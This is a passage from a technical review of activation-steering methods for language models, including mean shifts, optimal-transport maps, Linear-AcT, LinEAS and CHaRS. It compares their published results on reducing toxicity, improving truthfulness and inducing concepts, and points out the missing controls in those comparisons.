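| Full map, with gate | 9% | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean shift, without gate | 11% | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Full map, without gate | 3% | 36.4 | 54.0 |

With the gate, the full map was clearly more effective than the mean shift, but it made the completions less fluent and harmed ordinary prediction more. It performed about as well as training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, which also reduced toxic completions to 9%, with a perplexity of 30.3. Several other methods did better, including one that reached 2% at a perplexity of 27.2, but they required additional training or computing gradients during generation.

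Without the gate, the full map almost eliminated toxic completions but more than doubled perplexity on Wikipedia text. The two-dimensional example suggests why. A constant shift moves every activation by the same distance, whereas the full map multiplies an activation's difference from the toxic mean by W, so it can badly distort activations that do not come from the toxic distribution.

The full map's extra effect could come from matching the covariance or simply from a larger disturbance, since the map also moves activations further on average. Singh and colleagues did not compare it with a mean shift lengthened to the same average size. Another useful control would be a matrix that stretches activations just as much without matching the non-toxic covariance. Without such comparisons, the result does not establish that the spread of toxic activations affects how toxic the text is.

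The choice of layer limits the conclusion further. Singh and colleagues intervened on GPT-2's last hidden activation. After that point, the model only multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, possibly after a normalisation step, to get a score for every possible next token. A mean shift there raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount whenever the gate is open. With the full map, the amount depends on the activation. In both cases, no later layer computes anything from the altered activation, so the experiment cannot show whether the model's internal processing depends on a toxic region.

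### Estimating the covariance

The full map needs far more data than the mean shift. Llama2-7b activations have 4,096 coordinates, so the difference of means has 4,096 numbers. Each covariance has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so the two classes together have roughly d² unknowns, where d is the number of coordinates. Three hundred texts per class provide only 1.2 million numbers per class, and these are far from independent.

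The covariance of 300 activations is also singular. The activations vary in at most 299 directions, and the estimated variance in the other 3,797 is zero. The formula divides by the source's standard deviation in every direction, so in those 3,797 it would divide by zero.

The division is possible with more texts than coordinates, but the covariance estimate can still be poor. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are four times as many texts as coordinates. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, implies that the estimated variances will range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Even if two classes had the same covariance, their estimates would differ, and W would stretch some directions and shrink others because of sampling noise alone.

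One remedy is to reduce the number of coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which activations vary most. Singh and colleagues used it to reduce Llama2 activations to 768 coordinates for the biographies. However, PCA drops directions with little variance, and some of these may matter a great deal to the model's output.

Shrinkage keeps all the coordinates but pulls the estimated covariance toward a simpler matrix. Zhao and colleagues replace each estimate Σ with

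(1 − ρ)Σ + ρ(Tr Σ / k)I + εI,

where k is the number of coordinates, ρ lies between 0 and 1, and ε is a tiny positive number. The second term is a covariance with the same average variance in every direction and no correlations. This raises variances that are too small and lowers those that are too large. Belrose and colleagues also use shrinkage, because their samples contain only one to three times as many images as each image has coordinates.

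If ρ = 1, both covariances become multiples of the identity matrix. The map then shifts the mean and rescales all directions by the same factor. Increasing shrinkage therefore moves the full map gradually toward something close to a mean shift, so a researcher who reports that matching the covariance helps should say how much of the covariance structure the estimate retained. A coordinate-wise map is an intermediate option that matches the variance of each coordinate and ignores all correlations.

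Shrinkage makes the formula computable, but it can't restore missing information. In the earlier four-point example, the source class was (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the target class was (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both covariances are singular. With ρ = 0.05, the value that Zhao and colleagues use, the formula sends (1, 1) to about (0.16, 0.16), close to the target mean and far from either target point. It also multiplies any small deviation along the diagonal through the target points by more than six. Samples with fewer texts than coordinates are prone to the same problem, because the source and target activations may vary in largely different directions.

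### Later tests

In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) later applied the full map to a different kind of model, a text encoder that turns a whole biography into one vector. They changed the vector's gender class and trained a second model to turn the result back into text. Human readers judged 82% of the biographies moved from female to male to be about men, compared with 3% of the originals. In the other direction, readers judged 86% to be about women, compared with 10% of the originals.

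The map thus changed gender as intended, but it also changed some things that merely go with gender in the data. For example, doctors moved from male to female often lost the title "Dr." and became "Ms." Avitan and colleagues did not test a mean shift, so their results do not show what matching the covariance contributed. They also tried adding twice the difference of means after the full map, which produced more stereotyped text.

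*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) studied several kinds of intervention, including linear steering, in GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. The method separates the model's scores from the random draws that select each token, then reuses the same draws with and without the intervention, so differences between the two texts do not come from chance. Interventions aimed at gender also changed completions unrelated to gender.

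Zhao and colleagues made the most direct later comparison of means and covariances. They tried to stop three vision-language models, each with a 7-billion-parameter language component, from describing objects that were not in an image. For each of 5,000 images, they had one accurate caption and one with invented objects. The captions with invented objects supplied the source distribution, and the accurate captions supplied the target distribution.

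They chose a small set of directions instead of estimating a covariance over all coordinates. They took the main directions of variation for the inaccurate captions and removed whatever overlapped with the main directions for the accurate ones. The full map changed only the part of the activation in the remaining subspace. During generation, a gate compared the activation's likelihood under the two fitted Gaussians and moved the activation further if the inaccurate class fitted better.

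One experiment on LLaVA-1.5 varied the operation while keeping the subspace fixed. Without an intervention, 51.4% of captions contained an invented object. Removing the activations' components in the subspace reduced this to 37.8%, matching only the means reduced it to 32.0%, and matching the covariance too reduced it to 29.2%. The captions also came closer to the reference captions at each step. Applying the full map in a random subspace of the same kind gave 51.6%, no better than no intervention, so the choice of directions mattered more than the choice of map.

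Matching the means accounts for 19.4 of the 22.2 percentage points gained. Matching the covariance as well adds 2.8 points, or 14 of the 500 test captions, and Zhao and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison. The full map also scored higher on a broad test of image understanding, with 1,814 against 1,798 for matching the means alone. These results suggest a real but modest benefit from the covariance. As in the toxicity experiment, there was no control for the greater distance moved.

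Matching the covariance in a subspace of more than 32 dimensions made caption accuracy, caption quality and general performance worse. Estimation noise is a plausible reason, though the extra directions may also contain information the model needs. Within the subspace, each coordinate of the activations was roughly Gaussian, but their joint distribution deviated more noticeably from a Gaussian. The map therefore did not turn one distribution exactly into the other, even where it worked best.

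Covariance can also improve steering without being matched. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from the difference between one concept's mean and the average of all the concept means. They keep only the part in directions where the chosen concept's activations vary more than those of other concepts. The result is a single vector, so adding it does not change the activations' covariance.

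Xenos and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with four benchmarks each, and it beat the ordinary difference of means in all twelve cases. In a separate experiment, they drew about 90% of the training texts from one topic. The unfiltered vector then pointed largely along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and its steering score fell by 46%. For the filtered vector, the similarity was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%. Part of the benefit of covariance may come from finding a direction less mixed with unrelated features such as topic. They did not include the full affine map among their baselines, so it is unclear whether it would improve on a vector already free of such features.

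### Does the network use these statistics?

Belrose and colleagues used the same transport formula to study whether image classifiers tell classes apart by mean and covariance or by finer detail. They proposed two tests. In the first, they give images of one class the mean and covariance of another and check whether the network assigns them to that other class. In the second, they replace real images with random samples that have the same mean and covariance but as little other structure as possible, and check whether the network still classifies them correctly.

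Early in training, the networks largely passed both tests. Later they became sensitive to finer structure, and the mean and covariance no longer determined their outputs. These experiments altered input images, but the same reasoning applies to internal activations. The full affine map corresponds to the first test. If it changes a model's behaviour, the model responds to the change it makes in the activations, but may also respond to many other properties of the distribution.

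The second test would check whether the mean and covariance are enough. A researcher could replace the activations at one layer with random draws from a Gaussian that has the target class's mean and covariance, and see whether the later layers behave as they do on real target texts. This is harder for a language model than for an image classifier, because an activation that contributes to toxic text also contains information about the sentence's subject and grammar, which a random draw would scramble too. The researcher would have to keep that information fixed and randomise only the part related to the concept, and it is not obvious how to separate the two.

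## Optimal transport one coordinate at a time

Estimating the full affine map often takes more texts than researchers have. A coordinate-wise map takes far fewer because it treats each coordinate as a separate distribution of single numbers. Sorting those numbers is enough to find the optimal-transport map between two such distributions, whatever their shapes.

### Matching by rank

Suppose three toxic texts have the values 4, 0 and 2 at one coordinate of one layer, and three non-toxic texts have the values 11, 15 and 10. To turn the toxic values into the non-toxic ones with the smallest total squared change, we sort both lists and match them by rank, so that 0 goes to 10, 2 goes to 11 and 4 goes to 15.

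To see why, take two source values a₁ < a₂ and two target values b₁ < b₂. Sending the smaller source value to the larger target value, and the larger to the smaller, adds

2(a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁)

to the total squared distance. This is always positive, so uncrossing two such values lowers the cost. The cheapest matching therefore has no crossings, and only the sorted one has none.

For whole distributions, the map matches percentiles instead of ranks. A source value at the 90th percentile goes to the 90th percentile of the target distribution. Computing this map exactly would mean storing both distributions for thousands of coordinates at every layer, so Rodríguez and colleagues fit a straight line to the sorted pairs instead. They call their approach Activation Transport, or AcT, and the straight-line version Linear-AcT.

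### A straight line through the sorted pairs

Write a(i) and b(i) for the i-th smallest source and target values, and m_a and m_b for the two means. Linear-AcT is the map T(a) = ωa + β that makes

Σ (b(i) − ωa(i) − β)²

as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a, so the line sends the source mean to the target mean. With ã(i) = a(i) − m_a and b̃(i) = b(i) − m_b, the sum becomes Σ(b̃(i) − ωã(i))². Its derivative with respect to ω is zero when

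ω = Σãb̃ / Σã².

One version of the paper has a misprint in the denominator, Σb̃². The version that Rodríguez and colleagues published at ICLR 2025 has the correct formula.

In the example, the means are 2 and 12, Σãb̃ is 10 and Σã² is 8. The slope ω is therefore 1.25 and β is 9.5, and the map sends 0, 2 and 4 to 9.5, 12 and 14.5. The misprinted formula would give a slope of 0.71 and move the source values closer together, although the target values are more spread out than the source values.

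This resembles ordinary regression, except that the pairs come only from sorting. Each toxic text is paired with the non-toxic text of the same rank, which is otherwise unrelated to it, and the pairs usually change from one coordinate to the next.

The slope also equals rσ_b/σ_a, where σ_a and σ_b are the standard deviations and r is the correlation between the two sorted lists. r is 1 only if the distributions have the same shape. Here it is 0.94, so the moved values have 94% of the target's standard deviation. Linear-AcT matches the mean exactly but can leave the spread slightly too small. With only one coordinate, the full affine map uses the slope σ_b/σ_a, which matches the spread exactly.

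If ω is fixed at 1, the map moves every value by m_b − m_a. Rodríguez and colleagues call this version Mean-AcT. Applied to all coordinates, it adds the difference of means to the activation.

### What separate coordinates miss

Activations in Gemma2-2B have 2,304 coordinates, so a full affine map for one layer needs a matrix with 5.3 million entries, while Linear-AcT needs only 4,608 numbers. If the steering strength is fixed and the preceding operation in the model is linear, the researcher can fold the map into the model's existing weights, so the intervention adds no computation when the model runs.

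Mapping each coordinate separately ignores correlations between coordinates. If two classes differ only in how their coordinates vary together, apart from a possible shift in means, the sorted lists for each coordinate differ by a constant. The slope is then 1, and Linear-AcT reduces to a mean shift. In the earlier two-dimensional example, it would leave (1, 1) as far outside the target ellipse as the mean shift does. The exact percentile map wouldn't help, because it preserves the order of the values in each coordinate, so activations that rank high on two coordinates together still do so afterwards.

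The result also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes in that example by 45 degrees turns the difference in correlation into a difference in variance, which a coordinate-wise map can match. If the map does no better than the mean shift, that is evidence only against a role for differences in spread along the axes used.

### Strength, range and the order of fitting

For any transport map T, Rodríguez and colleagues define steering strength λ by

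T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a).

At λ = 0 each value stays where it is, at 0.5 it moves halfway to its mapped value, and at 1 it moves all the way. "Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations" presents this bounded scale as an advantage over steering vectors. For Mean-AcT, however, the formula simplifies to a + λ(m_b − m_a), which adds a multiple of the difference of means, as ordinary steering does.

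Linear-AcT has no gate, but when the aim is to remove a concept, it moves a coordinate only if its value lies within the range observed in the source sample. In the example, 4 moves to 14.5 but 4.1 stays where it is. The limit is there because a few hundred texts give little information about extreme values, and a map with a slope above 1 moves extreme values the furthest from where a mean shift would put them. Rodríguez and colleagues tried ranges from the middle fifth of the source values to the whole number line. The full observed range gave the best reduction in toxicity for an acceptable rise in perplexity, and removing the limit raised perplexity further. Non-toxic texts will often have values inside the range, so the map moves those values as well.

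The researchers also fit each map to averages over the tokens of a text, but apply it to activations at single tokens. Averages vary less than individual values, so a map that matches the distribution of averages may not match the distribution of single-token activations.

Rodríguez and colleagues fit their maps one layer at a time, running the model with the earlier maps in place before fitting the next one. They compared this with fitting all the maps separately on the unaltered model. Fitting in sequence gave lower toxicity in all six comparisons, but every difference was smaller than the variation between runs. It also gave slightly higher perplexity on Wikipedia text each time.

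The sequential procedure passes the target texts through the fitted maps as well. From the second steered layer on, each map therefore moves activations toward those that non-toxic text produces in the already altered model. These may differ from the activations that non-toxic text produces in the unaltered model.

### Toxicity and truthfulness

In 2024, Rodríguez and colleagues tested both versions on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. For toxicity, the models continued 1,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text, and a classifier scored their continuations. For truthfulness, the models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The table gives the results for the best type of layer, at strength 1.

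| Measure | Model | No intervention | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Toxic continuations | Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Correct answers | Gemma2-2B | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Correct answers | Llama3-8B | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

On toxicity, the differences between the two maps are far smaller than the variation between runs. On TruthfulQA, Linear-AcT, which matches both the mean and the spread, scores higher than Mean-AcT by 0.9 points in Gemma and 0.3 in Llama. In the Gemma toxicity test, it also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text slightly more, from 14.0 to 14.8, compared with 14.2 for Mean-AcT.

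These results provide almost no evidence that the spread of single coordinates affects toxicity. Gemma had little toxicity left to remove after the mean shift, but Llama had more, and the maps performed equally well there too. In GPT-2 Large, however, Singh and colleagues' full affine map reduced toxicity much more than their gated mean shift did. Correlations between coordinates could explain the difference, but the two studies also differ in the model, the layers and the use of a gate.

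### Does the effect peak on arrival?

A third experiment showed a clearer difference between the two maps. Rodríguez and colleagues collected 700 sentences about each of seven concepts, such as football, clouds and churches, and 700 sentences about other things. They fitted maps from the general sentences to the concept sentences in Gemma2-2B, then generated 500 sentences at each of several strengths. They used a language model to judge whether each generated sentence referred to the concept.

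Linear-AcT produced the concept most often at a strength of about 1, where the median across concepts was 87% of sentences containing it. At higher strengths the concept became rarer and the text quickly got worse. Mean-AcT peaked at a strength of about 2.5. A direction taken from a linear classifier's weights needed a strength of about 5 to do as well as Linear-AcT.

This is better evidence about a concept region than a high success rate alone. If the model writes about football because its activations resemble those for football sentences, the effect should peak when the two distributions match. This prediction could fail, because the activations determine where strength 1 lies, but it holds with Linear-AcT. Mean-AcT also matches the means at strength 1. At strength 2.5, it moves the source mean past the target mean by 1.5 times the original gap, at least at the first steered layer. Reaching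 the target mean was therefore not enough for the strongest effect.

However, Linear-AcT may peak near strength 1 partly because higher strengths erase differences between activations that the model needs to write coherent text. At strength λ, the slope of Linear-AcT is 1 + λ(ω − 1). If ω is 0.5, strength 2 gives a slope of 0, which sends every value to the same point, and higher strengths reverse the order of the values. A mean shift does neither at any strength. A useful control would be to keep the slope at ω and increase only the shift of the mean, but Rodríguez and colleagues did not try this.

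The figure of 5 for the classifier direction is less informative, because that vector's length depends on the training procedure. More importantly, its best strength for toxicity in Gemma was 1, 8 or 13 depending on the type of layer, while both transport maps did best at a strength of 1 on all three types. Since Mean-AcT also did best at 1, the toxicity results do not favour matching the spread. The maps also act at many layers at once, so even a clear peak would not show which layer's region matters.

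Full transport does not always produce the concept. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan later ran Linear-AcT at strength 1 on the same seven concepts in *Steering by Influence* (2026). The concept appeared in 71% of Gemma-2-2B's texts but only 25% of Llama-3.2-3B's. In Gemma, the score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 55% to 47%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 32 to 91. The steered layers differed somewhat from those in the original experiment, which may explain part of the damage.

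The calibration was more reliable in image generators. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps from ordinary image descriptions to the same descriptions with a style added, such as watercolour or cyberpunk. In SDXL, Linear-AcT at strength 1 raised the share of images in the requested style from about 12% to 95% and kept about 80% of their similarity to the original description. Its effect was strongest at 1 in both SDXL and a second model, FLUX, while the classifier direction worked best at 2 in SDXL and 1 in FLUX. Linear-AcT also helped keep out objects that the prompt had asked the model to omit, such as a pink elephant.

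### Fitting all layers together

Fitting maps in sequence does not account for each map's effect on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) instead fits the maps at all layers together. The method is called LinEAS, and the paper was published as *LinEAS*.

Each coordinate still has its own map ωa + β, but gradient descent now adjusts all the slopes and shifts at once. It minimises the sum, over all steered layers and coordinates, of

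(1/n) Σ (u(i) − v(i))².

Here n is the number of texts per class, u(i) is the i-th smallest value on the source texts with all the maps in place, and v(i) is the i-th smallest value on the target texts. This quantity is the squared *Wasserstein distance* between the two samples, meaning the smallest mean squared change in the values that turns one sample into the other. Because all the maps are in place, training accounts for how a change to an early map alters the values at every later layer.

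LinEAS takes its target values from the unaltered model, so at every layer it moves activations toward their natural distribution on non-toxic text. Training also doesn't use any measure of whether the model's output is toxic. Checking for a drop in toxicity therefore tests whether matching the activations changes the model's behaviour.

An optional penalty keeps the intervention small. One part sums the absolute values of ω − 1 and β over all coordinates, which pushes many of them to exactly zero and leaves those coordinates unchanged. The other part sums the lengths of each layer's ω − 1 and β vectors, which can remove the intervention from a whole layer.

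Rodríguez and colleagues fitted LinEAS without the penalty, using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs on two sets of prompts, the RealToxicityPrompts used before and a harder set written to provoke toxicity. The last column shows results for a much stronger method, which used reinforcement learning to train the model against the same classifier that scored the test.

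| Model | No intervention | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.0 / 23.1 | 1.5 / 13.9 | 1.1 / 12.7 | 1.1 / 7.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.0 / 13.4 | 1.6 / 7.8 | 0.7 / 4.0 | 0.8 / 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.3 / 18.6 | 2.2 / 11.1 | 2.3 / 12.1 | 2.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.9 / 25.2 | 2.3 / 16.0 | 1.9 / 15.4 | 1.3 / 6.6 |

LinEAS did better than Linear-AcT in three of the four models, most clearly in Gemma, and lowered MMLU scores by less than one point. Much of its advantage over Linear-AcT disappeared with 1,024 sentences per class, and on the harder prompts Linear-AcT did slightly better in every model except Gemma. LinEAS was also less sensitive to the choice of layer. With 32 sentences, Linear-AcT raised DeepSeek's toxicity from 4.3% to 5.6% when applied to the normalisation layers, while LinEAS lowered it to 2.3%.

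In the same experiment, adding the full difference of means to the middle layer did not noticeably reduce toxicity in any of the four models, even with 1,024 sentences per class. If the shift did bring new toxic activations to the non-toxic mean, then matching the means at that layer was not enough to reduce toxicity. Adding the difference at every layer reduced toxicity but severely damaged the models. With 32 sentences per class, Gemma's MMLU score fell from 53% to 27%, which is close to guessing. This is probably because the shifts accumulate from layer to layer, which sequential and joint fitting both avoid.

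With the penalty, LinEAS kept its effect on Qwen-7B's toxicity while changing only about 1% of the coordinates, and it did less harm to the model's general performance. The other 99% may still contribute to toxicity, because changes to a few early coordinates spread to many later ones, and a different selection might work equally well.

Joint fitting also made maps easier to combine. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted separate maps for five concepts, including elephants and fishing, then applied two of them in turn. Both concepts appeared in 1.3% of texts with Linear-AcT and 19% with LinEAS and its penalty, compared with 17% when the prompt asked for both. But on single concepts, Linear-AcT did better than LinEAS without the penalty, at 82% against 73%. Maps probably combine poorly partly because the first moves activations away from the distribution the second was fitted on.

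### Weighting the examples

All these maps treat every text in a class as an equally good example of the concept. Dixon and colleagues instead give more weight to texts that express it strongly. They measure this strength with *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's output would change if one text had more weight in its training.

To define a concept, the researchers write prompts with two possible endings, only one of which expresses the concept. For "giraffe", a sentence about something tall seen through a window might end in a giraffe or a cloud. They then estimate how much extra training on each text would raise the model's preference for the giraffe endings. The estimate is lower for texts that would also change many unrelated predictions. They compute these scores separately for each layer and convert them into positive weights that add up to 1.

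Rank matching then needs a small change, because a heavily weighted text can have more than one match. Suppose two source texts have equal weight, and two target texts have weights 0.75 for the lower value and 0.25 for the higher. All the weight of the lower source value is matched to the lower target value, while the weight of the higher source value is split equally between the two target values. A least-squares line through these weighted pairs gives the new slope and shift. When the aim is to remove a concept, the weights apply to the source texts instead.

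Dixon and colleagues added the weights to both Linear-AcT and LinEAS. The table shows toxicity on the harder prompts, as judged by a language model, and the MMLU score after the intervention.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxic | MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B: toxic | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21.9% | 55.0% | 22.4% | 56.2% |
| Linear-AcT | 9.8% | 52.4% | 19.3% | 51.7% |
| Linear-AcT, weighted | 5.9% | 43.8% | 19.5% | 27.6% |
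| LinEAS | 8.3% | 52.0% | 11.5% | 55.4% |
| LinEAS, weighted | 7.3% | 52.0% | 9.7% | 55.4% |

Weighting made LinEAS modestly better at reducing toxicity without lowering its MMLU score. Weighting Linear-AcT reduced toxicity only in Gemma and badly damaged both models. The pattern was similar for the seven concepts. Weighted LinEAS raised the share of Llama texts with the concept from 29% to 42%, though MMLU fell from 50% to 41%. Weighted Linear-AcT raised the share by one point in Gemma, where MMLU fell to 27%, and almost never produced the concept in Llama.

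On TruthfulQA, weighting helped Linear-AcT when there were few examples. With 32 pairs of true and false answers, it raised accuracy from 24.5% to 27.8% in Gemma and from 27.4% to 30.1% in Llama. With 1,024 pairs, it made no difference in Gemma and lowered accuracy by two points in Llama.

In a test with 1,000 toxic comments, the weights in the middle layers were so concentrated that only 10 to 100 comments effectively counted. When the aim is to induce a concept, full transport (strength 1) therefore moves activations toward a small, selected part of the concept region and away from the natural distribution of the whole class. Fitting a line to so few effective examples may also explain some of the damage from weighted Linear-AcT.

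If the weighted maps work better because their examples express the concept more strongly, then some parts of a concept region affect behaviour more than others. Researchers could test this by comparing the influence weights with equally concentrated random weights, and with weights based on how far each activation lies along the difference of means. Dixon and colleagues found that ranking activations by this distance agrees only weakly to moderately with ranking them by influence, but they leave for future work a comparison of how well different weightings steer.

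## Classes with several clusters or a curved shape

The mean shift, the full affine map and Linear-AcT each apply one formula to the whole source class. This can work well if the activations form a single cloud. But if they form several clusters or lie along a curve, different parts of the class may need to move in different directions.

The mean and covariance don't reveal clusters. Suppose that at one coordinate, half the source activations are −1 and half are 1. In the target class, three quarters are 0, an eighth are −2 and an eighth are 2. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so the full affine map leaves the source activations unchanged, at values that no target activation has. Matching by rank solves this for a single coordinate, but it misses clusters that differ in how the coordinates combine.

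### Pairing the clusters

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* introduces CHaRS, a method that treats each class as a mixture of Gaussian clusters. The optimal-transport map between two such mixtures has no general formula, so CHaRS first computes how much of each source cluster should go to each target cluster, then moves activations between the paired clusters. Using Gaussian transport for each pair would require estimating a covariance for every cluster, which takes a lot of data. CHaRS instead assumes that paired clusters have equal covariances, so the map for each pair is a constant shift.

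The method has four steps:

1. **Cluster both classes.** The k-means algorithm splits the source activations into k clusters and the target activations into another k. Source cluster i has mean aᵢ and contains a share pᵢ of the source activations. Target cluster j has mean bⱼ and share qⱼ.
2. **Pair the clusters.** A table P, called the plan, records how much of each source cluster goes to each target cluster. Row i must add up to pᵢ and column j to qⱼ. Among all such tables, CHaRS uses the one that minimises Σ Pᵢⱼ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖² + ε Σ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ.
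3. **Compute a displacement for each source cluster.** This is the vector from the cluster's mean to the average of its destinations, Dᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼbⱼ − aᵢ.
4. **Mix the displacements.** An activation h moves by α Σ wᵢ(h)Dᵢ, where α is the steering strength. The weight wᵢ(h) is proportional to pᵢ exp(−‖h − aᵢ‖²/s), and the weights add up to 1.

In the second step, the first term is the transport cost, and the second favours plans that spread each cluster over many destinations. With a small ε, the plan sends each cluster to one or a few nearby ones, while with a large ε it sends every cluster to nearly the same mixture of destinations. In the fourth step, s controls how quickly a cluster's influence falls with distance. With only one cluster per class, CHaRS adds α times the difference of means.

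The researchers compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, fitting both methods one layer at a time. The table gives the percentage of continuations rated toxic, first by a trained classifier and then by a language model.

| Model | No intervention | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 2.9 / 10.8 | 0.7 / 4.6 | 0.5 / 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.8 / 14.6 | 1.9 / 7.7 | 1.2 / 4.8 |
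| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 / 10.3 | 1.8 / 6.1 | 1.0 / 5.0 |

CHaRS reduced toxicity more in all three models, though in Gemma the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. It also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text slightly more than Linear-AcT did. The comparison does not show that the clusters caused the improvement, because the toxicity baselines did not include Mean-AcT or any other difference-of-means method.

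The second test used FLUX.1, an image generator. The researchers fitted the maps from 512 ordinary captions to the same captions with a style added. With CHaRS, the cyberpunk style peaked at a strength of 0.8, and the images still matched the original captions fairly well. Linear-AcT needed a higher strength and lost more of the original content. CHaRS also changed some content. In one picture of a man standing in front of horses, the horses became cars.

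The researchers also showed 44 people pairs of images, one from each method. For the sketch style, people chose the CHaRS image 79% of the time as the better match to the style and 63% of the time as the better match to the caption. For the cyberpunk style, the figures were 54% and 60%. The standard deviation is about three points, so the 54% is only weak evidence of a difference.

### The displacements average to the difference of means

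Makarov re-examined CHaRS in October 2026 and proved that the plan has no effect on the average displacement. If each cluster's displacement counts in proportion to the cluster's size, the average is always the difference of means:

Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼbⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ
= Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ
= μt − μs = d.

The first line multiplies the definition of Dᵢ by pᵢ, which cancels the division by pᵢ. The second line holds because column j of the plan sums to qⱼ. The third line holds because the average of the cluster means, weighted by cluster size, is the class mean.

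Suppose the source clusters have means (0, 0) and (0, 4), and the target clusters have means (2, 0) and (4, 4). In both classes, the first cluster contains 75% of the activations and the second contains 25%. The source mean is then (0, 1) and the target mean is (2.5, 1), so the difference of means is (2.5, 0).

The sharpest plan sends the first source cluster to the first target cluster and the second to the second. The displacements are (2, 0) and (4, 0), and their weighted average is 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (4, 0) = (2.5, 0). The most blurred plan sends both source clusters to the overall target mean. The displacements are (2.5, 1) and (2.5, −3), and their weighted average is also (2.5, 0).

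The plan therefore only decides how to divide the same average shift among the clusters. Whether this matters for a particular activation depends on its weights. Subtracting the identity from the formula for the shift at strength 1 gives

Σᵢ wᵢ(h)Dᵢ − d = Σᵢ (wᵢ(h) − pᵢ)Dᵢ.

An activation whose weights equal the cluster shares moves by exactly d under any plan. If nearly all the weight goes to the nearest cluster, the sharp plan moves an activation at (0, 4) in the example by (4, 0), to the second target cluster. A mean shift would move it to (2.5, 4), well short of that cluster.

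*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* takes the factor pᵢ in the weights from the row sums of the plan. The plan's constraints force each row to add up to the cluster's share, so this gives the same weights as using the shares directly. A badly matched cluster therefore keeps its full influence, although the paper argues that using the row sums reduces it.

### CHaRS at its default settings

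The released code for the toxicity experiments averages the activations over each text, groups each class's averages into four clusters, and then applies the map to single tokens. Makarov tested these settings on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, using maps fitted on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments.

He found that the distance factor in the weights hardly varied between clusters. For a typical token, the largest of the four factors was only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest. The cluster means, each an average over many whole texts, lie close together and far from any single token, so a token is about equally far from all four. The weights therefore stayed close to the cluster shares, and the average shift differed from the difference of means by only 0.7% to 2.7% of its length.

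The text the models produced was also very similar. Makarov applied each method at a single layer while the models continued 3,000 toxic prompts. At strength 2, CHaRS and the difference of means produced identical continuations for 54% of the prompts in Gemma and 46% in Granite. He found no significant difference in toxicity at strengths 1, 2 and 3.

A test may find no significant difference because it has too little data. Makarov therefore also ran equivalence tests, which count two methods as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within a margin chosen in advance, here 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. He compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT, which adds the difference of means at each layer, using the CHaRS researchers' own code and applying the maps at every layer. All eight tests, covering two models, two strengths and two measures, found the methods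 equivalent. CHaRS's toxicity ranged from 1.6% below Mean-AcT's to 3.1% above it.

Makarov did not find the advantage that CHaRS had on Gemma in the original toxicity experiment, where it left 21% less toxicity than Linear-AcT. He did not test Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, where the original advantages were larger (36% and 43%). A weaker baseline probably does not explain the Llama result, since Rodríguez and colleagues found almost no difference between Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT in that model. Makarov also fitted each method only once, so his tests don't show how much the results would vary with refitting.

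For image styles, nobody has checked how much the weights differ from the cluster shares. The identity also holds for them, so the advantage over Linear-AcT could come from the clusters or from the difference of means alone.

### Thirty-two clusters of tokens

The identity also shows that making the weights depend strongly on the activation gives a map that differs from a mean shift. Makarov fitted such a map, which he calls selective, on about 30,000 single tokens per class. It has 32 clusters, a sharp plan and weights that fall quickly with distance. With the default settings, the distance factor for one of the nearer clusters can be at most e (about 2.7) times that for another. In the selective map, the limit is e¹⁰ (about 22,000).

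For comparison, he built a nearly constant map. It uses the same 32 clusters and the same plan, but gives every cluster almost equal weight for every token, regardless of cluster size. All tokens then move by nearly the same vector, but that vector is not the difference of means. In the two-cluster example above, equal weights under the sharp plan would give a shift of (3, 0) instead of (2.5, 0).

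The table shows how much more or less toxicity each map left than the difference of means at the same strength.

| Map | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | +5% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Selective, 32 clusters | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Selective, 4 clusters | −16% | −31% | −1% | −18% |
| Nearly constant | −22% | −30% | −14% | −29% |

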